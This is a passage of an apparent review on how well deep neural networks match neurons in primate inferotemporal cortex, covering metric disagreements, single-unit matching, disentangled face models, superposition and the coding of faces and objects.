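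Avitan and Golan ran a recovery test with realistic noise, using human judgments instead of brain recordings. In the task they simulated, a person sees three images and picks the odd one out. A network does the task by comparing the similarities *S* of the three pairs. The probability that it picks image *a* is

*P*(*a*) = exp(*S*ᵦ𝒸/*T*) / [exp(*S*ₐᵦ/*T*) + exp(*S*ₐ𝒸/*T*) + exp(*S*ᵦ𝒸/*T*)]

where the subscripts name the two images in a pair, the third image being *c*, and *T* controls how variable the choices are. Suppose the similarity is 2 for a dog and a horse and 0 for the other two pairs, with *T* = 1. The network then picks the car with a probability of 7.4/9.4, or 79 per cent.

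The researchers fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgments by remixing all the features in each network's final layer. They set *T* so that the networks' choices would be as variable as people's. Then they generated artificial choices from one network at a time and refitted all 20 networks to those choices from scratch. They tested whether the network that had generated the choices would predict new ones best.

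With a few thousand artificial choices for fitting, the method found the right network less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. With 100,000 choices it succeeded less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million it stayed below 80 per cent. Giving every network the same number of features did not help. Some networks, especially a version of CLIP, were picked too often. Networks were harder to identify if fitting had greatly changed their pattern of similarities, or if their effective dimensionality was high after fitting.

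Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify but made predictions of human judgments less accurate. A researcher who chooses the method with the highest scores will therefore tend to choose one that is worse at distinguishing networks. Avitan and Golan caution that their results don't show how severe this trade-off is for neural data, in which each image produces many continuous responses instead of a single choice. Their figures also depend on the 20 candidates, and with 30, recovery levelled off near 70 per cent.

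### Equal accuracy for different parts of the response

*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues, May 2026) examined which parts of the brain's response a network predicts. In an area with only two voxels, for example, most images might make both voxels rise or fall together, while curved objects also make the first slightly more active than the second. The shared change and the difference between the voxels are two dimensions of the area's response. A network that predicts only the shared change would have high average accuracy but miss the effect of curvature.

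The researchers used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs several times. They split the repetitions into halves, predicted one half from the other, and kept the response dimensions that reappeared reliably. They then scored each network prediction from 0 to 1 on how fully it covered each of these dimensions. For comparison, predictions from another person's brain scored 0.96 on the most reliable dimension and averaged 0.87 across the ten most reliable, with more reliable dimensions given more weight.

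Nakamura and colleagues tested trained and untrained copies of four networks. In 29 cases, the two copies of a network predicted an area with accuracies within 0.01 of each other. On average, the trained copies in these cases were only 0.0024 more accurate, but their coverage was 0.149 higher. In 23 of the 29 cases, the difference in coverage was larger than 90 per cent of the differences between equally accurate human brains, and the trained copy had the higher coverage in 21 of those.

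These recordings covered V1 to V4 but not IT, where training improves prediction more and such ties should be rarer. Still, if a trained network and one with random weights predict equally well, accuracy is a poor guide to what the trained network has learned. The method shows that two networks predict different dimensions, but not what those dimensions mean.

Combining many measures might expose a network that works differently from the brain, since it should eventually fail one of them. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* found little agreement among Brain-Score's measures, however, and showed that the overall ranking depends heavily on how researchers combine them. Brain-Score's ranking averaged each network's neural and behavioural scores. Behavioural scores varied more and accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the overall score, compared with 33 per cent for neural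 scores. The top two networks ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural measures. Averaging each network's rank on every measure instead produced an order that correlated with the original at only 0.47.

The measures may disagree because similarity to the brain has several separate aspects, or because some measures are faulty. Either way, an overall score cannot identify the network that works most like inferior temporal cortex (IT).

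### Images that separate equally scored networks

Ordinary photographs are a weak test when all the candidate networks respond to them similarly. Researchers can instead use the networks to design images that should draw different responses.

*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to IT. It compared ResNet-50 with an adversarially robust version, trained to resist small image changes designed to fool a network. The two networks predicted IT responses to natural images almost equally well.

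For each recording site, the fitted weights define an encoding axis, the direction in the network's feature space along which the predicted response rises. The researchers used each network to create a series of images that should move the site's activity along this axis in steps. They designed each image by working back from the predicted response to the pixels, so the image depends on the computations in every layer in between. The next day, they showed the images to the same monkey.

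The robust network's images controlled the neurons precisely, and firing followed the intended steps. The ordinary network's images controlled them much less. The robust network mainly strengthened the contours of objects, including face-like curves, whereas the ordinary one mostly changed textures, for example by adding fur-like patterns. The two networks had nearly the same IT score but linked the same neurons to different image properties, so someone who assumed that the ordinary network used IT's features would have misunderstood that network.

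The comparison involved only two networks, and part of the difference may have another cause. Images from a robust network may stay closer to natural photographs, which were used to fit the weights. This would give the robust network an advantage even if its normal processing were no more like IT's. But the experiment does show that networks with equal scores on photographs can give very different results when someone changes the image.

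Two different images are model metamers for a layer if they produce the same activity there. Researchers use them to test what information a network discards. For example, a pooling step that keeps only the largest of four values outputs 5 for both (5, 2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 4, 4), so later layers receive the same input in both cases. In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues made metamers by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until a chosen layer responded as it did to a natural photograph. They then asked people what the images showed.

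People often could not recognise metamers made from late layers at all, although the network treated each one like the original photograph. Other networks often failed to recognise them too, so each network was ignoring some differences that the task did not require it to ignore. Changes in training made the metamers easier to recognise but did not remove the problem. A network's score on brain benchmarks did not predict how recognisable its metamers were. The experiment measured people's judgments, not IT activity, but it shows that a late layer can match the brain well on photographs and still treat two images as identical when they look completely different to a person.

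A third approach uses controversial stimuli, which are images that two candidate networks classify differently. A program adjusts the pixels of any starting image until, for example, one network confidently classifies it as a 3 and the other as a 7. People then judge the image, and at least one of the networks must have predicted their answer incorrectly. In 2020, Tal Golan, Prasad Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte tried this with handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. Networks that had learned what images are likely to look like predicted people's judgments better than networks that had only learned to assign labels, but no network explained the judgments fully.

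The Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review of this approach by Golan, Heiko Schütt and Kriegeskorte. The review connects the approach to Bayesian optimal experimental design, in which researchers choose the experiment they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. Han and colleagues suggest a version for telling architectures apart. Convolutional layers first combine nearby parts of an image, while densely connected layers can combine distant parts immediately. Images that reveal whether distant parts affect each other's processing might therefore distinguish the two designs, even if their overall scores are the same.

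These tests are better at ruling networks out than at proving one right. A network that passes a test with a controversial image has done better than the particular network it was compared with, but an untested network with a different mechanism might have passed too.

### The argument from what successful networks share

Some researchers think the ties are informative, because if many designs succeed equally, the features they share may be the ones that matter for vision. Storrs and colleagues tested nine networks that differ in depth, filter sizes and connections, but all consist of many layers of nonlinear filters with growing receptive fields. The researchers argue that these shared properties matter more than the differences when the networks are used as models of human vision. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate each property's contribution.

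*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) supports the argument more directly. Chen and Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training images, and measured the extent to which each one recurred in other networks. They found a set of dimensions that diverse networks shared, and these universal dimensions were also the most similar to the brain in comparisons with human fMRI data. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

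This is good evidence that equal scores do not come from flexible fitting alone. It also helps explain why a language model can predict IT, if some of the shared dimensions describe similarities between things in the world and any system that learns enough about the world acquires them.

However, the small number of dimensions may be partly due to the recordings. Nakamura and colleagues found that, by their measure, three dimensions accounted for 89 per cent of the reliable signal in early and middle visual areas. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had found that a single animate/inanimate feature matched human IT about as well as a whole layer of AlexNet. If fMRI reliably detects only a few broad distinctions, networks that share those distinctions will look equally brain-like, and their finer features will hardly affect the score, whether or not the brain shares them.

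If Chen and Bonner are right, knowledge of IT could help people interpret the dimensions that many networks share, whether convolutional or transformer. But a network has thousands of units, and fewer than ten shared dimensions leave most of their activity undescribed. Shared dimensions also cannot explain why two networks behave differently. For example, ResNet-50 altered fur-like textures to drive an IT neuron, while its robust version altered contours.

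## Do single units match single neurons, or only mixtures of units?

The responses of some single units in deep networks resemble those of single recording sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex more closely than expected by chance. But a weighted mixture of units usually predicts a site's responses far better than any one unit does, and many units in high-scoring networks match none of the recorded neurons. The best example of one-to-one matching comes from a network trained to represent different properties of a face in different units.

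The difference matters because people label units one at a time. If a neuron that responds to smiles matches only a mixture of units, the label "smile" applies to the mixture and not to any single unit in it.

### Two networks with the same score

Suppose a plain network has a unit A, which outputs 1 for animals and 0 for everything else, and a unit B, which does the same for round things. A mixed network carries the same information in two other units:

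C = (A + B)/√2 and D = (A − B)/√2

Suppose also that an IT neuron responds as 2A + B.

| Image | A (animal) | B (round) | C | D | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2 |
| Ball | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |
| Curled-up hedgehog | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3 |
| Chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distances between images are the same in both networks, as in the earlier example of the dog and the car. A weighted sum also predicts the neuron perfectly from either network, with weights of 2 and 1 on A and B, or 3/√2 and 1/√2 on C and D. But only the plain network's units are easy to name. In the other network, C responds equally to the dog and the ball, and D gives the same output for the hedgehog and the chair.

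Each image is a point in a plane, and the mixed network describes the same points using axes turned by 45 degrees, with one axis flipped. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that most popular measures of similarity, including RSA and centred kernel alignment, ignore such rotations. RSA does so when it uses Euclidean distances. The correlation distance in Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte's study can change under rotation, because it subtracts each pattern's average across units, but it doesn't compare individual units either. Linear predictivity is even more permissive, because the fitted weights can stretch the axes as well as turn them.

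Rotation matters inside a network because rectification acts on each unit separately. It leaves A and B unchanged but turns D's −0.71 for the ball into 0, which halves the distance between the responses to the dog and the ball. Training might therefore favour some axes over others, and a measure that ignores rotation cannot detect this.

### The best single unit for each site

Arend, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Single units in a deep neural network functionally correspond with neurons*, replaced the weighted sum of units with a single unit. They used recordings of responses to 2,560 images of rendered objects from 88 sites in macaque V4 and 168 in IT. For each site, they searched all the units in each of 14 networks for the one whose responses correlated most strongly with the site's. In NASNet-large, the network with the best IT score, the median correlation was 0.62 for V4 and 0.43 for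 IT.

The IT figure corresponds to about 19 per cent of the variance in a site's responses. That is far below the 48.5 per cent that Yamins and colleagues explained with mixtures of units, although only they corrected for noise.

Arend and colleagues mostly chose and scored each unit on the same images, which favours networks with more units to choose from. But luck alone cannot explain the result, because with 2,560 images the best of a million pure-noise units would reach a correlation of only about 0.1. For one network, they also checked the match on images they had not used to choose units, and found that they had enough images for the correlation to level off.

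The matched units also encoded object category partly as IT does. A classifier trained only on these units identified an object's category from the IT recordings 38 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. But each electrode recorded one to three neurons, so a unit that matches a site may not match a single neuron. The score also excludes units that were not matched to any site.

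### Matching whole populations

Another drawback of matching each neuron to the unit that fits it best is that a large enough network can score highly against networks that are very different from each other. Khosla and Williams illustrate this with three small networks. X and Y have three units each and nothing in common. Z has six units, three identical to X's and three identical to Y's. Z therefore scores 1 with both X and Y, even though they score 0 with each other.

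One-to-one matching prevents this by using each unit only once and choosing the pairing with the highest average correlation. For the plain and mixed networks, the best pairing is A with D and B with C. Both correlations are 0.71, so the score is 0.71 even though the distances between images are identical in the two networks. A measure has to detect this kind of difference to be relevant to labels for units.

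Strict pairing requires populations of equal size, which a network and a set of recordings almost never are. Khosla and Williams's soft matching lets units share partners in fixed proportions. If one population has *N* units and the other has *M*, each unit in the first has a share of 1/*N* to give away and each unit in the second must receive exactly 1/*M*. The score is

*s* = max Σ *P*ᵢⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ

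where *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between unit *i* and unit *j*, *P*ᵢⱼ is the share that passes between them, and the maximum is over all permitted ways of dividing the shares. X's three units can give only half of their total share to their doubles in Z, because those doubles can receive no more. The rest has to go to units with which they have nothing in common, so the score is 0.5 instead of 1.

With this measure, Khosla and Williams found that the responses of individual units recur across networks more than chance would predict, both in deep layers of artificial networks and in biological networks. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that Khosla and colleagues later found what it calls privileged axes in networks trained on vision and hearing, and in sensory areas of the cortex. An axis is privileged if it recurs in independent versions of a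 system, such as two networks trained from different random weights, or a network and a brain. Researchers test for this by randomly rotating one system's axes and measuring the match again. If the original axes, which correspond to individual units, match better than the rotated ones, they are privileged.

So the axes are not arbitrary, and the brain and these networks partly share them. This supports the claim that the match extends to individual units. But a result above chance can still leave most of a unit's activity unmatched, and people may not be able to name an axis even if it recurs. For example, two networks might both have a unit for a texture that nobody can describe.

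### Could two brains pass the same test?

Strict matching may be too demanding a test, since even two brains of the same species would fail it. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, note that the number of neurons in the neocortex can differ by a factor of two between people. They propose comparing a network with a brain by the same method that works between brains. Their inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. If a network belonged in the animal population, these mappings should predict an animal's responses from the network's, and the network's from the animal's.

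To find suitable mappings, Thobani and colleagues began with copies of one AlexNet-style network, which stood in for animals and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Soft matching predicted one copy from another less accurately than linear regression did. Its scores also made layer 2 look less similar to layer 3 than to layer 4. Even regression was only moderately accurate in the middle layers.

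The cause was the threshold, a smooth version of rectification. Before the threshold, the copies' activities were almost linearly related at every layer. The threshold weakened this relation, and the next layer's weighted sums restored it. Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the threshold in one copy, fitted a weighted sum, and applied the threshold again to predict the other copy. This method predicted the same layer in another copy more accurately than regression did, and it separated different layers better.

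The result weakens the case against networks whose units don't match single neurons. If the units in two copies of one network don't match one to one, a similar mismatch between a network and a brain doesn't show that they compute differently. But the mismatch makes labels harder to transfer, because someone who had labelled every unit in one copy would still need fitted mixtures of units to say anything about the units in the other.

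*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) uses the differences between animals to set a standard for models. Researchers choose a measure and use it to compare every pair of animals, then the model with every animal. The model passes if its distances from the animals are not systematically larger than the animals' distances from one another. A complete model of an animal would have to pass on behaviour as well as on internal activity.

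By this standard, existing networks do well on the classic IT recordings, which they predict about 90 per cent as well as one monkey's recordings predict another's. Differences between monkeys may therefore partly explain why IT scores have levelled off at about half the explainable variance. Feather and colleagues conclude that the field needs new data more than slightly higher scores on the old. The monkey-to-monkey score might rise with more electrodes, because a few dozen sites are a small sample from which to predict another brain. Each measure is also a different test, and passing with linear regression does not show whether a network's single units match single neurons.

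### Predicting the network from the brain

A weighted sum can leave out any unit that doesn't help predict the neuron. Suppose we add a unit E to the plain network, that E responds to foliage in the background, and that no IT neuron does. The sum gives E a weight of zero and still predicts the neuron perfectly. A network could contain thousands of units like E without lowering its score.

Reverse predictivity measures how well recorded neurons predict each unit in a network, reversing the usual direction of the regression. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, found a marked asymmetry in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex: networks that explained about 50 per cent of the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Prediction between two monkeys' neurons worked equally well in both directions.

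They call the units that IT predicts well "common" and the others "unique". *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), a companion study by the same researchers, found that the common units were better at predicting how accurately humans and macaques tell objects apart.

Of the measures in use, reverse predictivity bears most directly on whether IT can help people understand a network. If IT neurons cannot predict a unit's responses, knowing everything about those neurons will not reveal what the unit responds to. But predicting a unit well is not enough to label it, because the prediction may depend on a mixture of neurons rather than a single one.

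The asymmetry could partly come from sampling. Researchers can measure every unit in a network layer, but only the few neurons in a monkey that their electrodes reach. Neurons elsewhere in IT might predict the "unique" units. The comparison between monkeys cannot rule this out by itself, since the samples from both monkeys are small.

An experiment from August 2026 suggests that the network's training matters too. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) trained versions of ResNet-50 without labels or neural data and controlled how one layer spread its variance over its principal directions. The variance along direction *i* is roughly proportional to *i*^(−α), so a larger α concentrates the variance in the first few directions. To control α, they added a penalty to the training objective that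 grew as α moved away from a target.

With the same 168 IT sites, reverse predictivity rose from 12 per cent in the ordinary network to 29 per cent in the networks with the largest α, so the low starting score cannot be due to the number of electrodes alone. Forward predictivity fell. The researchers call the reduction modest, but their combined score for the two directions, 2*FR*/(*F* + *R*), rose only from about 20 to 31 per cent. That implies a final forward score of roughly 33 per cent, down from more than 40.

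The networks also ended up with lower effective dimensionality. A layer that varies in fewer directions is easier to predict from any small set of signals, so some of the gain may come from removing features that IT lacks rather than adding features that IT has. Removing those features could still help someone trying to understand the network, because it leaves fewer units that can't be described with the help of knowledge about IT.

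### Single units that match single face neurons

The best evidence for a match between nameable units and single IT neurons comes from Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*. They used a β-VAE, a network that learns to compress images without labels. An encoder turns a face into the activities of at most 50 latent units, and a decoder reconstructs the face from them. Training maximises

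E[log *p*(*x*|*z*)] − β · KL(*q*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

where *x* is the image and *z* the latent activities. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The KL term measures how far the encoder's output for an image departs from a fixed reference, in which every latent unit varies independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

For a latent unit to which the encoder assigns mean μ and standard deviation σ, the departure is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero for a unit that doesn't respond to the image, which has μ = 0 and σ = 1. A unit with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 has a departure of 2.3, which becomes a penalty of 9.3 when β is 4. The network therefore uses a unit only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. Because the reference treats units as independent, the penalty also discourages them from carrying overlapping information. With a suitable β, single units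 tend to take on separate properties, which researchers call disentangling.

Higgins and colleagues trained 400 of these networks on 2,100 greyscale photographs of faces, using 40 values of β and ten random starts for each. They kept the 51 most disentangled networks, judged by how consistently networks with the same β learned the same units. The selection used no labels or neural data. To show what a unit encodes, they varied its activity while holding the others fixed and observed how the reconstructed face changed. In one network, 11 units controlled properties such as age, hairstyle and smiling.

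The neural data came from 159 neurons in AM, one of the patches of macaque IT that specialise in faces. Two monkeys had seen the same photographs, mirrored left to right. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of latent units by lasso regression, which penalises the total size of the weights and so tends to keep only a few. They then measured how concentrated the weights were. If *p*ᵢ is unit *i*'s share of the total weight and there are *N* units, then

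alignment = 1 + Σ *p*ᵢ log_*N* *p*ᵢ

With four units, the alignment is 1 if a single unit has all the weight, 0.5 if two share it equally, and 0 if all four do. The network's score is the average alignment across neurons, with more influence given to neurons with larger weights. Unlike linear predictivity, the score depends on the axes. A neuron that responds only to animals has an alignment of 1 with the plain network, where A alone predicts it, and 0 with the mixed one, where C and D contribute equally to the prediction.

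The β-VAEs' alignment with the full recorded population was statistically indistinguishable from that of equally small sets of real neurons. It was higher than every alternative's, including a deep network trained to recognise people, autoencoders without the stronger penalty, and a face model built by marking 80 landmarks on each photograph. Alignment collapsed when the researchers replaced the neurons with random mixtures of neurons, which shows that the units match individual neurons and not just the information in the population.

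Across all 400 networks, disentanglement and alignment correlated at 0.96. The researchers could also use 12 neurons to reconstruct faces that the network had not been trained on, with each neuron setting the one latent unit it matched.

For faces, single neurons can match single units, including some that represent features we can name. One neuron's responses tracked the unit for gender, and another's tracked the unit for smiling. Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing*, found something similar in people: a disentangled face model had mostly interpretable dimensions and predicted fMRI responses well.

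The labels were less certain than the examples suggest. Three hundred people chose a label for each unit from 17 options. On average, 32 per cent chose the most popular label, compared with about 12 per cent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11 to 71 per cent. Some of the disagreement was between similar labels, such as hair length and hair density.

The match was also partial. For only about a tenth of the neurons, a single latent unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 dimensions of the landmark model. The alignment score doesn't reflect this, because neurons that no unit explains don't affect it. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of units cannot fully describe faces, which they attribute to the small training set. The photographs were cropped frontal views without strong expressions, and the researchers kept only neurons that strongly preferred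 faces, so the study doesn't show whether neurons elsewhere in IT divide up objects as neatly.

The experiment also does little to explain ordinary recognition networks, which were among the alternatives that did worse. The β-VAE's units can be named because its training objective encourages them to represent separate properties. People named them by looking at reconstructed faces, without using the neurons, and the network then helped to interpret IT. An engineer who wanted to make a network legible this way would train it to disentangle properties, and the resemblance to IT would be a by-product.

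### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Superposition, the storing of more features than a network has units, may explain why ordinary networks match single neurons poorly. For example, two units can store three features if the features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in a feature's direction and adding the two products gives 1 if that feature is active and −0.5 if one of the others is. A threshold removes the −0.5. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. But each unit responds to several unrelated features, so neither has a simple label.

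A sparse autoencoder is an added network meant to recover the features. It turns a layer's activities into a longer list of numbers, keeps only the few largest, and learns to reconstruct the original activities from them. If superposition is the right description and training succeeds, each number in the list stands for one feature.

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) showed that superposition lowers unit-by-unit scores even when two networks have the same features. If every unit in one network carries a single feature and every unit in the other mixes *n* features equally, the highest correlation between their units is 1/√*n*. This is 0.71 for two features, as with the plain and mixed networks, and 0.58 for three.

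They tested this on pairs of tiny networks that had to store 64 known features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks with different random starts arranged their shared features differently. Replacing the units with the features found by sparse autoencoders raised the soft-matching score considerably for the networks with 16 and 32 units, but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because the two networks had few features in common. The same replacement also improved matching between the deep layers of image-recognition networks, as well as linear predictions of human fMRI responses.

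Low scores for single units may therefore understate how many features a network shares with the brain, although the fMRI result cannot show that these features match single neurons. If superposition spreads the shared features over many units, people need to label the features instead of the units. They would have to extract the features with a sparse autoencoder before comparing them with IT, and could then examine them directly.

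In late 2026, researchers began to dispute whether units are as tangled as this account assumes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, an image network with a famous unit that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the unit detects a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in one language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a language model's neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

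The news report also quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 language models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment, though these are a smaller share of the model's neurons.

Cammarata's result for image networks is more directly relevant to the comparison with IT. Almost none of the units in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but after some standard changes to the architecture, at least 99 per cent were. Engineers had introduced those changes to help deep layers learn, not to make networks more like the brain.

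## How well is IT itself understood?

Researchers understand parts of inferotemporal (IT) cortex well, especially the patches that respond to faces, but many of its neurons are still hard to describe in words. Showing that a network unit resembles one of these neurons does little to explain the unit. Several of the most accurate accounts of IT also describe it in terms of a deep network's features, so using those accounts to explain a network would be circular.

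### Hands and faces

Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender (1972), in *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*, studied 263 neurons in 17 anaesthetised macaques. Of these neurons, 205 were in IT and the rest were near its border with an earlier visual area. One day the researchers could not make a neuron fire with any pattern of light until they waved a hand at the screen. They spent the next 12 hours testing paper cut-outs. No simple physical property explained which cut-outs made the neuron fire most, but it fired more for shapes that the researchers thought looked more like the shadow of a monkey's hand.

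This description is easy to understand, but it makes no numerical predictions, so we can't say how much of the variance it explains. It also covers very few cells, since only three neurons preferred hand-like shapes. At least three others responded better to complex coloured pictures, such as photographs of faces and trees, than to the standard bars of light, but the researchers never worked out which features mattered. Most neurons seemed to have a unique range of preferences.

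Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984) carried out the first systematic survey with both simple and complex stimuli, in *Stimulus-selective properties of inferior temporal neurons in the macaque*. They found neurons that responded selectively to faces or hands, even when the picture changed in size or position. These responses depended on the arrangement of many specific features. Many other neurons were selective for shape, colour or texture.

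### The axis code for faces

The most precise account of IT neurons concerns faces. Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, recorded from 205 neurons in the face patches of two macaques while the animals looked at 2,000 computer-generated faces. To make the faces, they marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 photographs and separated the landmark positions, which give the face's shape, from the rest of its appearance. They described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for shape and 25 for appearance.

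They found that a face cell's firing rate is roughly a weighted sum of these numbers:

*r* = *c*₀ + *c*₁*f*₁ + *c*₂*f*₂ + … + *c*₅₀*f*₅₀

Here *f*₁ to *f*₅₀ describe the face, *c*₀ is a constant, and *c*₁ to *c*₅₀ define the cell's preferred axis, the direction in the space of faces along which its firing rises. Suppose there were only two features and a cell had *c*₀ = 10, *c*₁ = 3 and *c*₂ = 1. A face with the values (2, 1) would give a response of 10 + 6 + 1 = 17, and a face with the values (1, 4) would give 10 + 3 + 4 = 17. The cell's response would not distinguish the two faces, because they are at the same position along its axis.

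Chang and Tsao tested this prediction. For each cell, they designed faces that differed greatly from one another but not along the cell's axis. The cell's response stayed nearly the same across these faces, which counts against the idea that a face cell represents one particular person.

The axis model, with a curve added to allow for responses that don't rise in a straight line, explained an average of 57 per cent of the variance in the responses of 32 cells. Noise limited any model to about 72 per cent, so the axis model explained about 80 per cent of the explainable variance. A rival model, in which a cell fires more the closer a face is to one preferred face, explained 42 per cent of the total variance. The researchers could use the responses of all the recorded cells to pick the right face out of 40 about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing.

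An axis that is easy to define mathematically may still be hard to describe in words, because most of the 50 dimensions change several parts of the face at once. The first shape dimension, for instance, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. The average cell responded to about six dimensions. Some cells may be simpler than this suggests. In *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches*, researchers swapped the eyes, mouths, heads and bodies of different macaques in realistic pictures. Neurons in two face patches responded mostly to local features and hardly at all to particular combinations of them.

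In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that the study "cracked the code" for recognising individual faces. They point out that researchers had long known that face cells fire at different rates for different faces, and had already proposed that the cells identify a face collectively. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* notes that researchers at first examined Chang and Tsao's axis code only for unfamiliar faces.

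### From faces to a map of objects

In 2020 Pinglei Bao, Doris Tsao and others extended the idea from faces to objects. According to a summary by the laboratory BSPL, *A map of object space in primate inferotemporal cortex* (2021), they used 51 objects from six categories, each shown from 24 viewpoints. No one had a standard set of numbers for describing every object, so they derived one from AlexNet by passing the images through the network and finding the directions along which its sixth layer's activity varied most.

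According to *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe*, the first direction runs roughly from stubby to spiky shapes and the second from animate to inanimate things. The two directions divide objects into four groups, and IT contains four networks of regions, each preferring one group. The known face patches prefer stubby animate things, and the body patches prefer spiky animate ones. Of the other two networks, one prefers stubby inanimate objects and the other prefers spiky inanimate objects.

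Bao and colleagues could reconstruct the objects reasonably well by pooling responses from the four networks. But reconstruction tests the whole population, so it does not show how much of a single neuron's response the map explains. Two directions are also a coarse description of IT. The same study that describes them found gaps between the strips of IT that prefer animate things, and the four networks cannot account for these gaps.

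### A code that changes within a tenth of a second

If every IT neuron has one fixed axis in this space, researchers should find the same axis whether they use faces or objects to measure it. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested this in the face patches of three macaques. They showed most of the animals over 1,500 faces and all of them 1,392 objects, and described each image by 60 numbers from AlexNet's sixth layer.

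A cell's face axis and object axis were almost unrelated, and neither explained any of the variance in the cell's responses to the other category.

The timing of the responses showed why. Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the two axes agreed, and both pointed towards face-like images. This code is good for detecting a face. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the face axes changed across the whole population, a switch that objects did not trigger. In one patch, 62 per cent of cells clearly reversed their preference along the two broadest dimensions, and cells developed new preferences for finer details. For example, one cell began to distinguish faces with close-set eyes, a sharp chin, a masculine appearance and a light complexion from faces with the opposite properties. The later code was better for telling individuals apart when the researchers used many cells.

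A face cell therefore encodes at least two different things, depending on when its response is measured. Chang and Tsao decoded faces from responses between 50 and 300 milliseconds, a window that covers both the early and late responses. A decoder that Shi and colleagues trained on the early responses failed completely to reconstruct faces from the late ones.

The switch also limits which findings about face cells can apply to a network. AlexNet computes each unit's activity only once per image, and in the same analysis its units had similar axes for faces and objects. Someone who interpreted an AlexNet unit by what a matching face cell does after 100 milliseconds would probably get it wrong. Shi and colleagues think connections within the patch cause the switch. They showed that a simple recurrent network whose units inhibit their neighbours can also reverse its axes.

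### Neurons that nobody can put into words

All these experiments began with images that people had chosen. In 2019 Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues instead used neurons' responses to guide the choice. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into an image. They showed a monkey a set of generated images, kept the lists whose images made an IT neuron fire most, recombined them with small random changes, and repeated this over many generations.

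The evolved images often made the neurons fire more than natural photographs did. Some resembled animals or people the monkeys knew, while others combined shapes, colours and textures in ways that fitted no recognisable category. A person looking at an evolved image still has to guess which of its properties excite the neuron.

The image that most activates a neuron may also be a poor summary of what the neuron does. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that many V4 neurons respond in a graded way along an axis between the images that activate them most and least, so a description of such a neuron would have to cover both ends. It is still unknown whether these axes are built from a small set of shared components, which would let people describe them with a manageable vocabulary.

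Even "face cell" may be a misleading label. In 2023 Kasper Vinken, Livingstone and colleagues found that the responses of neurons in and around the face patches to hundreds of non-face objects predicted how strongly each neuron preferred faces. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues recount in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) that a model fitted only to the non-face images could predict responses to faces. The features that faces and objects shared were not simple, since properties such as roundness explained little of the variance. In another experiment they cite, researchers generated images that strongly activated face cells but that people did not find face-like.

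Vinken's results suggest that face cells respond to general visual features that are common in faces. Shi and colleagues agree about the first 100 milliseconds but find a code specific to faces after that. They point out that Vinken's study did not analyse how tuning changes over time.

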